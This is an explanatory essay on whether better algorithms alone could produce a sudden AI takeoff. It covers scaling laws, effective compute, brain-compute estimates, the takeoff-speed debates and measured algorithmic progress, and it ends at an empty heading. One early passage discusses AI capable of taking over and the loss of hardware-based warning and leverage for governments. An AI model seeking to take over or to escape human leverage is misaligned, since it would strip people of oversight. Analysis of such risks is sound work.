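# Whether better algorithms alone could cause a sudden AI takeoff

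## What a takeoff without more hardware would mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A sudden takeoff lasts about a year or less. AI progress depends on hardware (the chips on which developers train and run their systems) and software (the algorithms and training data). Adding hardware takes time because companies have to manufacture the chips and build data centres to hold them, but developers can use a better algorithm on the chips they already have. Whether software alone could produce a takeoff within months is disputed.

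*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers a takeoff without more hardware possible. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less. It focuses on the software version because feedback is quick. A developer can use an improved system for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

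If a takeoff needed no hardware build-up, chip-equipment makers and governments might also lose a source of warning and leverage. Greenblatt and Mallen, two researchers on AI risk, point out that a developer who wants vastly more chips needs new factories and the cooperation of firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Those firms and their governments would see what was coming and have some leverage over it. If AI outclasses top human experts before 2040, Greenblatt and Mallen give a 75% chance that developers could then reach AI capable of taking over without first using AI labour to raise chip production more than tenfold above trend, and about a 60% chance that this is how events would go. A reader of their post objected that AI progress has always come from scaling up chips, spending and algorithms together. The reader argued that algorithms have always improved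 faster than chip production, so the historical trend already includes that advantage, and saw no obvious reason for algorithms to pull far ahead later.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a very large body of text through the model, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly at each position to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns grammar and facts because they improve its predictions, without anyone entering them by hand. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, treats this simple process as the source of a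 model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways to harness it.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 5%, the penalty for the token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, about 3.0. If it is 50%, the penalty is about 0.7. The loss is the average penalty over all the tokens in a test text. Researchers also call it log-perplexity, because its exponential is called perplexity. A loss of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Comparing losses means little unless the test text stays the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes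 how OpenAI scored 13 of its models on one fixed set of its own code.

Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. They train it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the result. Raschka's summary is that pretraining gives the model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

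Loss is therefore an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this gap using 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The study compared each model's loss with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. At the same pretraining loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best such models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed models of the leading companies. Still, a software jump could clearly happen in post-training without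 changing the loss. Loss is also hard to compare between companies because it varies with the dataset and the way text is cut into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. It grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives the loss for a given amount of compute. One common form is

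L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is a floor that no model of this kind gets below, and researchers fit the remaining constants to experiments. As N and D grow, the two fractions shrink, but ever more slowly. If the part of the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.05, to take a made-up but not absurd exponent, then ten times the compute removes only about 11% of it. This is why developers buy chips in such quantities, and why a method that gets the same result with fewer operations is worth so much.

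### Efficiency gains and effective compute

OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* defines algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability. If an old method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10^24, the efficiency gain is 10×.

Epoch AI explains the idea with a graph of ability against training compute, where each step along the horizontal axis is a tenfold increase in compute. With the old method, ability rises as compute increases. A better method shifts the whole line to the left, by one step if the efficiency gain is 10×. The developer can then reach the old ability with a tenth of the compute, or use the same 10^25 FLOP to reach an ability that would have required 10^26 FLOP with the old method. The 10^26 figure is called effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

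*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) started from a 300,000-fold growth in the compute used by the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. It estimated that better algorithms multiplied this by a further factor of 25, so effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold.

A takeoff without more hardware would require getting more ability from the same compute, and some efficiency gains do not provide that. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the language model it learned from, for 3% of the compute. This is a more than thirtyfold gain, but someone had to train the large model first, and distillation does not by itself make the next large model more capable. A drop in the compute needed to match existing models is therefore weak evidence that developers can suddenly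 build more capable ones.

The neat sideways shift also assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) drops the assumption and writes the gain as a function f(C): the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Suppose that the loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) under the old method and as C^(−b) under the new one. Setting the two equal gives

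f(C) = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

When a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is constant. When b is larger, the new line on the graph is steeper as well as further left, and the gain grows with compute. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.06, the exponent is one sixth, so every millionfold increase in C multiplies the gain by ten. The gain may therefore look trivial in a small experiment and enormous in a large training run. This complicates any claim about software alone, because the developer gets the enormous gain only by adding chips.

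### Three routes to a sudden jump

Greenblatt and Mallen list several ways AI could advance rapidly without a large expansion of chip production. Three of them could produce a sudden jump, and assessing each one requires different evidence.

One route is a single large breakthrough, a new method that either delivers a big gain at once or makes many easy improvements possible in quick succession. Evidence for it would be a past change of method that brought a large gain within months on about the same compute. Greenblatt and Mallen suggest OpenAI's o1 and o3, 2024 models that reason at length before answering, as a possible example. The best test would be to train models with the old and new methods, using equal compute at the scale of the leading models. This route would look less likely if past breakthroughs turned out to be dozens of small improvements under one name, or if they produced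 large gains only after years of growth in compute.

Another possibility is a feedback loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. No single discovery has to be large. The loop can run on a fixed stock of chips because better software reduces the computing power each model needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers while using as much computing power as today's models, the chips of one leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Greenblatt and Mallen think even a one-off speed-up from automation, without a runaway loop, might be enough.

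The speed of the loop matters as much as the gain from each turn. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one turn the generation time. Chan and colleagues give three months as a current length for a training run. If every turn needed a new run of that length, a year would hold four turns, and each would have to deliver about a 5.6× gain to reach 1,000× in total. With monthly turns, each would need to deliver about 1.8×. The case for this route would be stronger if AI systems invented training methods as good as the best human ones and extra research effort still produced enough progress as the easy ideas ran out. A need for ever larger experiments would weaken the case, because the supply of chips for them is also fixed.

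The remaining route is a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that exists but that current methods or budgets leave unused. A developer with a sudden reason to spend, such as an impressive new model or a rush of revenue, could buy or rent far more of it, and progress would jump without new factories. To assess this route, one needs to know how many suitable chips exist, what share of them the largest training runs use, and how quickly a developer could get the rest. The route stretches the phrase "without more hardware", because the developer uses more chips even though the world need not expand its capacity to make them. Greenblatt and Mallen accept this looser meaning, and don't count it as an expansion of chip production even when factories switch from phone chips to AI chips.

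### What a jump is worth in years

A gain of 10× or 1,000× means little until one knows how fast things move anyway. Suppose that the training compute of leading models grows 4.1× a year and that software efficiency grows 3× a year. Effective compute then grows by 4.1 × 3, or about 12× a year. A sudden efficiency gain of size G is worth

log G / log 12.3 years

of ordinary progress. For a 10× gain that comes to 0.92 years, or 11 months. For a 1,000× gain it comes to 2.75 years. Because of the logarithm, the second gain is a hundred times the first and worth only three times as much.

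Both rates are illustrative. The 3× is close to the finding of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, though estimates of this rate vary enormously. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends a figure of 4–5× a year for the growth of training compute, and its newer *Trends in AI* gives 5×. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a round 10× a year for effective compute, which makes a 1,000× gain equal to exactly three years of ordinary progress. A given jump stands out less when ordinary progress is faster. If training compute grew 5× a year and software 10×, the same gain would equal only about 1.8 years.

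Converting gains into years of ordinary progress hides how much of that progress comes from added compute, which matters when hardware stands still. In the example, compute accounts for more than half of each ordinary year's progress, measured in logarithms. Software alone, improving at 3× a year, would need 2.1 years to deliver a 10× gain and 6.3 years to deliver 1,000×. To deliver 1,000×, or 2.75 years of ordinary progress, in one year on fixed chips, software would have to improve at a little over six times its usual pace. Nobody knows how many years of ordinary progress separate human-level AI from AI far beyond it, so no particular gain can be taken as the threshold for a takeoff.

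Any supposed example of a software jump raises three questions. First, how large was the gain at the scale where it matters, and did it bring new abilities or only reduce the compute needed for existing ones? Second, how fast did it come? A 1,000× gain over six years is roughly what progress of 3× a year would produce anyway. Third, did it need more hardware, whether for the final training run, for the experiments that led to the method, or for the gain to appear at all?

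## The human brain as evidence for a far more efficient way to learn

The oldest argument that a breakthrough could come without new chips is based on the human brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less text than a language model. A person who takes in 150 words a minute for five hours a day meets about half a billion words in 30 years. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on some 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as much. Yet the person can found a company or work out a new scientific theory. If the brain can learn this way, a much better learning method than today's must exist, and a developer who found it might be able to run it on existing chips.

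The brain's 20-watt power use is weaker evidence than it seems, because energy use depends on hardware as well as software. Over 30 years, 20 watts add up to about 5,300 kilowatt-hours. An H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, draws around 700 watts and would use that much in ten months. Part of the brain's energy efficiency comes from the physics of its cells, and no algorithm can reproduce that part on silicon. The number of operations a learning method needs is a fairer measure of its efficiency.

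### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether an AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Their posts were later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought a single system could make the jump within weeks or even hours. One reason was that the human brain evolved under roughly constant selection pressure, and each further gain in intelligence does not seem to have taken exponentially longer than the last. He also pointed out that people have improved their tools and science without ever redesigning their own brains, a limit that would not apply to an AI able to rewrite its own design.

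*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, which later scored the two men's predictions, collects Yudkowsky's claims about hardware. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996.

Hanson's main counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart had set out to build tools that would help the team build better tools, which is close to the loop Yudkowsky had in mind. He also understood earlier than almost anyone what those tools would look like. The team still did not become radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large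 community of builders and users. If intelligence is like that, no single idea will supply most of it. Hanson also credited AI's successes to falling hardware costs, which let researchers run old methods with more computing power.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom* sides with Hanson on hardware. The deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the compute that developers used for training runs doubled about every six months. Hanson did worse on Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, which he had thought well of and Yudkowsky rightly expected to fail.

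The scoring shows how researchers made progress while chips were getting cheaper. It is much weaker evidence about the smallest computer that could support a mind. Yudkowsky later said researchers used so much compute because their own limits had kept them from finding a more efficient method. That explanation is nearly impossible to refute, and it leaves the brain as the only working example of such a method.

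### Byrnes's version

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, revived the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, no matter how much developers scale them up, and that a different kind of AI that learns like the brain will replace them.

Byrnes's evidence is mostly anatomical. The human cortex consists of some 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He thinks it is more or less one general learning algorithm that starts random and learns everything from experience. Its design must also be simple enough to fit in the genome, and has changed little since humans and chimpanzees diverged. Humans used this same brain to invent farming, computers and rockets, though it had not evolved for any of them. Byrnes calls whatever makes this possible a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

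Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run a system that thinks as well and as fast as a person. He expects that getting from the first clearly relevant results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, has millions of person-years going into the same stretch. Byrnes expects this stretch to last at most two years, and possibly no time at all if a single training run reaches both points. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford such a run. No feedback loop would be necessary, because the method would be powerful before it was used for any AI research.

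Byrnes expects such a short gap because of how the two kinds of system learn. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text, which lets it improve quickly at first but offers no obvious way to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself from the start. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting it far past that level took little extra work.

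The comparison is only partly convincing. A board game has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so the program can practise millions of times and always learn whether it succeeded. Founding a company offers no such practice or clear feedback. Readers of Byrnes's post also pointed out that the core of a modern language model is simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, too, yet developers needed years to get from that core to today's systems. Developers might also combine a brain-like method with imitation of human text, and the hybrids would probably be useful long before the pure version was finished.

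Part of the essay also depends on Byrnes's forecast that language models would remain research aids comparable to a search engine. If they become much more capable than that, they might find a brain-like method themselves. The argument from anatomy would still hold, because a better way to learn could exist however capable language models become.

### How much computation a lifetime of learning takes

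Estimating the possible gain requires an estimate of the brain's computing rate. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. Carlsmith most trusted the method that counts signals between cells. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between them. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, then 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, which Carlsmith thinks plausibly covers learning as well.

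Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He compares estimating how much computation would be enough to counting the bricks in an old bridge, since a better design might use fewer.

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second uses about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30. Developers rarely publish the training compute of their largest models, but Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If training compute kept growing at 4–5× a year, the largest runs passed 10^27 FLOP by early 2026. A person learns with about a thousandth of that compute.

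| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | 30 years of learning (FLOP) | Compared with a training run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 100,000 times less |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 10,000 times less |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 1,000 times less |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 10 times less |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 1,000 times more |

The second row uses the figure Greenblatt prefers. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so on this estimate one chip could run about ten human equivalents and complete a 30-year education in a little over three years. A hundred chips could do so in 12 days, if the learning divides neatly among them and they work at full speed. With Carlsmith's 10^15, 12 days would take a thousand chips. Leading developers already own clusters much larger than that.

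Byrnes guesses that the new method will need a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. The largest training run that a developer documented that year, for Google's PaLM, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousandth of that is about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than the figure in the top row of the table. For Byrnes to be right, either the brain must use less compute than the low end of Carlsmith's range, or the machine must need much less experience than a person.

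At the illustrative rate of 3× a year, ordinary software progress would take about six years to reach 1,000×, so a brain-like method would be remarkable mainly for delivering the gain all at once. The developer could then use the other 99.9% of the compute to train a larger network, train for longer, or run many copies at once. How much ability that would add depends on how the new method scales, which can't be inferred from human brains because they are all roughly the same size and learn for roughly one lifetime.

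### What the comparison leaves out

A common objection is that evolution did much of the learning before the person was born. But the genome is too small to pass on anything like the contents of a library. It has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds less than a gigabyte, whereas the parameters of a large language model fill hundreds of gigabytes. Evolution could still have supplied an excellent design for learning and drives that point a child towards useful experience.

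The brain's design took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error across enormous numbers of animals, and the 10^24 FLOP figure includes none of it. The 10^27 figure for a language model also leaves out the years of experiments that led to its training method. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of the compute needed to use each method once someone has it. Finding the brain's method could take much more compute, and therefore a great many chips, even if using it takes few.

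The two kinds of learner also end up with different abilities. A leading language model has learned more law, medicine and programming than any person, in dozens of languages, and some of its compute goes toward that breadth. Nobody has measured how much computation a brain would need to learn the same material, which would take many thousands of lifetimes at the rate people read. So the 1,000× in the table may overstate the saving on what language models already do well. For abilities they lack, the ratio has no meaning, because no amount of compute has yet matched human performance.

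Byrnes accepts that a brain-like system would not know everything at first, but argues that this would matter little because the system could learn any subject as soon as it needed to. This is reasonable if the system learns much faster than a person. At human speed, it would need years to learn each profession.

The brain shows that an efficient learner is possible, but not when someone will build one. Carlsmith warns that even a correct estimate of the brain's computation would not mean that equally capable AI is close, since creating the software is a separate problem. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes, who thinks the answer is simple, still expects it to take probably 5 to 25 years.

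### Would a worse version come first?

If someone does eventually find the method, whether it causes a jump will depend on how well the versions just before it work. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that they would work nearly as well. He reasoned that it is easier to find a slightly worse way of doing something than the best way, so before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have built one a little less powerful, which will already have transformed the world. The essay became the standard case for a gradual takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist side from Hanson.

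Even a "gradual" takeoff would bring faster economic growth than any in history. Christiano calls a takeoff gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In the past, world output took decades to double.

The human brain looks like a counterexample to gradual progress, since chimpanzees have most of the same brain structures and have built no technology. Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for building technology, and that technological ability appeared suddenly in humans as a side effect. AI developers try to make each system as useful as they can, so they should find and sell the intermediate versions. An investor who would pay a fortune for the final system would also have paid half as much six months earlier for one that was less capable but still very profitable.

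Yudkowsky replied that evolution's aims don't matter here. The human brain shows that a fairly small design change can produce a huge range of new abilities, and AI developers could stumble on such a change too. The first nuclear reactor is an example of how much a small change can matter. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes 0.999 more on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. A slightly worse reactor existed an hour before the first one worked, but it was useless as a source of power.

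Byrnes argues that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle held the new method back for years after it started to look impressive, and was hard to remove even with hundreds of person-years of work. He cannot think of such an obstacle. A shortage of chips would not be one if the method needs so few. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a great deal of money at stake, and the examples he finds, such as wheels on suitcases, are mostly modest.

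The strength of Christiano's argument depends on whether people would pay for half-finished versions. A new kind of learner now has to outperform language models before it attracts many customers or much investment, so a worse version could exist for years and have no effect on the economy. Its developers would then have little reason to scale it up until it was close to overtaking language models. On the other hand, language models have become the weaker AI that arrives first and changes the economy. A brain-like system would enter a world that already had capable AI, so the jump from earlier AI would be smaller than if it had arrived in 2008.

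A reader suggested to Christiano that a new algorithm might suddenly solve typical problems a hundred times faster. Christiano replied that he knew of no such case with significant economic impact, but that even one would shift his view a bit. The most obvious candidate from the history of AI is the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

### A concrete proposal

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern, an independent writer on AI, proposes a method that people could try, which most versions of the brain argument lack. Gwern thinks that brains generalise well because they have an enormous number of connections for the amount they experience. By Carlsmith's figures, a brain has 10^14 synapses and a life lasts 10^9 seconds, which gives 100,000 synapses for every second of life.

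Gwern proposes to imitate this by training a network with several trillion parameters on a small, varied and heavily filtered dataset. Training would take relatively few steps, but each step would change the parameters much more than usual, with the size of the changes rising and falling in cycles. Gwern hopes these large changes would move the network away from solutions that rely on memorised detail and towards one that captures the underlying rules. Researchers have seen something similar, called grokking, in small networks, which sometimes memorise their examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learn the general rule.

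The proposal illustrates Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano well, because Gwern expects the network to perform poorly until near the end of training. A developer who stopped halfway would have a bad model and no sign that a good one was coming.

Training could require only modest compute. It takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so five trillion parameters and ten billion tokens would need about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which falls between Greenblatt's and Carlsmith's figures for a human lifetime. Few hobbyists would have enough chips, though. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of about 125 H100s, and training needs several times more memory than that. Large developers have that many chips to spare.

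Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" to be right, and no one has tested it at scale. Gwern suggests starting with arithmetic and classifying small images, using difficult examples and ones designed to fool the network. Good results would justify the multi-trillion-parameter run, although results on arithmetic could easily fail to carry over to language.

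## The transformer and the measured fall in training compute since 2012

Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. Most language models before it were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size. A transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available and calculates how much each one matters for the next prediction. The switch to transformers is the best historical candidate for a single breakthrough in training efficiency. Its contribution is hard to judge without knowing how much training methods have improved overall, and estimates of that vary enormously.

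### The overall record

The best-known early measurement comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI counted the operations needed to train newer networks to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Over the same seven years, chips improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient.

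The 44× figure depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the required compute halved every 7.7 months for a target of 60%, but every 0.67 months for 88%.

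For language models, the standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues. They did not retrain old models. They collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on the same few collections of text, and fitted a scaling law with an added time term:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−α′t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β′t)

L, N and D mean the same as before, and t is the number of years since a reference date. Both terms shrink as t grows, so a later model gets a lower loss from the same N and D. Each year of progress lowers the loss as much as multiplying D by e^(β′/β) and N by e^(α′/α) would. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the yearly efficiency gain is the product of these two factors.

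The team compared about 90 versions of this formula by checking how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* with updated data widened the interval to 2 to 22 months, so the required compute could be falling by a factor of anywhere from 1.5 to 64 a year.

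Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000×, which later papers quote for 2012 to 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold in the same period. In a separate calculation, more compute and data accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in prediction, and better algorithms for the other 5–40%.

Nobody has observed a 22,000× gain directly. The largest gain between any two models in the dataset is below 10,000×, and the team warned that recent methods might bring little or no benefit to a very small model. They also tried letting the exponents α and β change over time, so that better methods make the scaling curve steeper, and these versions of the formula fitted almost as well. The data therefore don't show whether progress shifted the whole curve sideways or made it steeper, and the difference matters a great deal if compute stops growing.

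### How fast is progress now?

Later estimates mostly use benchmark scores instead of loss, and they tend to be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability using 38 benchmarks. They estimated how much ability rises with compute from Meta's Llama models, because each Llama family has models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to software, and got about 6× a year. The result depends heavily on which family is used to estimate the effect of compute, and is 4× a year with Llama 2 and 20× with Llama 3.1.

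MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured the fall more directly. For each level of ability, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median line falls by 16× a year, and a weighted average by 60×. Lines like these often rest on a handful of models. Anson Ho gave an extreme example with only two models in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the yearly gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million.

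| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmarks, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Benchmarks, including post-training | 20× (overall guess) | 2× to 200× |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× (overall guess) | 2× to 50× |

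Ho calls his 10× figure a guess and thinks the evidence behind all these numbers is poor. He is more confident that the true figure is at least several times a year, partly because different methods agree on this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is further evidence, since it used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a rate of 2–5× a year.

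Most of these figures describe catching up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reproduce an existing ability. A takeoff needs progress at the frontier, where better methods added little between late 2022 and early 2025. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released in that period. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold, so small models became much better. But the best-scoring model at the end of the period had used about 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start, and this growth alone was enough to explain its higher score.

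### Whitfill's objection

The time term in the 2024 formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this is false. The resulting errors may not average out, because developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

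If the best-resourced labs also have the best algorithms, their models do well for both reasons. The formula includes only the data, so the fit overstates the effect of data, attributes too little of the improvement to the passage of time, and underestimates the rate of progress. If a lab with better algorithms instead stays ahead with less data, the fit overestimates the rate.

Whitfill found a hint that the second kind of bias dominates. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary only the amount of data give an exponent β of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. If the higher value is right, the 2024 fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold, because that rate depends on β′/β. The required compute would then halve every six years instead of every eight months.

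Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons. For example, the 2024 team's preferred formula leaves out E, the floor on the loss. The total loss falls proportionally more slowly than the part above the floor, so leaving out E makes both β and β′ smaller, though their ratio may change little. The 2024 team reported that including the floor hardly changed the halving time.

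The assumption that developers are equally good is certainly wrong. Mertens and colleagues found that some get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Even after allowing for lasting differences between developers, they estimate that shared progress cut the required compute 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or 3× to 4× a year. This doesn't fully answer Whitfill, because a developer's algorithms can also improve relative to its rivals' during the period, but it makes a halving time of six years hard to believe for recent models.

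### Taking the gain apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify the improvements that would account for a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a working system with an older version to see how much performance suffers. They used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

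Most of the components made little difference. A newer activation function, the operation that a network applies between its layers, gave a 1.17× gain. A better way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and switching from plain gradient descent to AdamW, the usual procedure for adjusting parameters, gave 1.67×. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a sensible range. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps altered the result by less than 5%.

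The combined gains were also smaller than the product of the separate gains. The team built a "retro" transformer with four components returned to roughly their 2017 state. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55× as efficient, but the measured difference was 1.33×. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts do not suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

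Some improvements are hard to test on such a small model, so the team took estimates from other papers: about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs (which run only part of the network for each token), up to 3× for better data, and 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Together with the measured 7.9×, these multiply to about 76×. The 22,000× figure is 290 times larger than this combined gain from known improvements.

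### Gains that grow with compute

The proposed explanation is that the largest improvements work better at larger scale. To test this, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTMs and up to 29 million for the transformers. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a line to the best results at each level of compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The 7.9× figure is the same measurement as the one in the ablations, since an adjusted loss of 3.4 corresponds to an unadjusted loss of 5.3.

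The modern and retro transformers, by contrast, improved with scale at nearly the same rate as each other. So did transformers trained with AdamW and with plain gradient descent. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer had changed the slope of the scaling curve, while the later refinements had only shifted the curve.

The formula given earlier for a scale-dependent gain, f(C) = constant × C^(1 − a/b), uses the compute C that the old method would need. In terms of K, the compute that a developer actually spends on the new method, the same relation is

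gain = constant × K^(b/a − 1)

The fitted exponents are a = 0.067 for LSTMs and b = 0.089 for the retro transformer, so the gain grows with compute K as K^0.33. Every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain, so it would double about six times from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and calculated a total gain of 3,360× over an LSTM.

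| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing, make up 88% of the total. Earlier versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave larger totals. One version's abstract gave 6,930×, and some commentary quotes the first version's figure of more than 20,000×.

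### The Chinchilla correction

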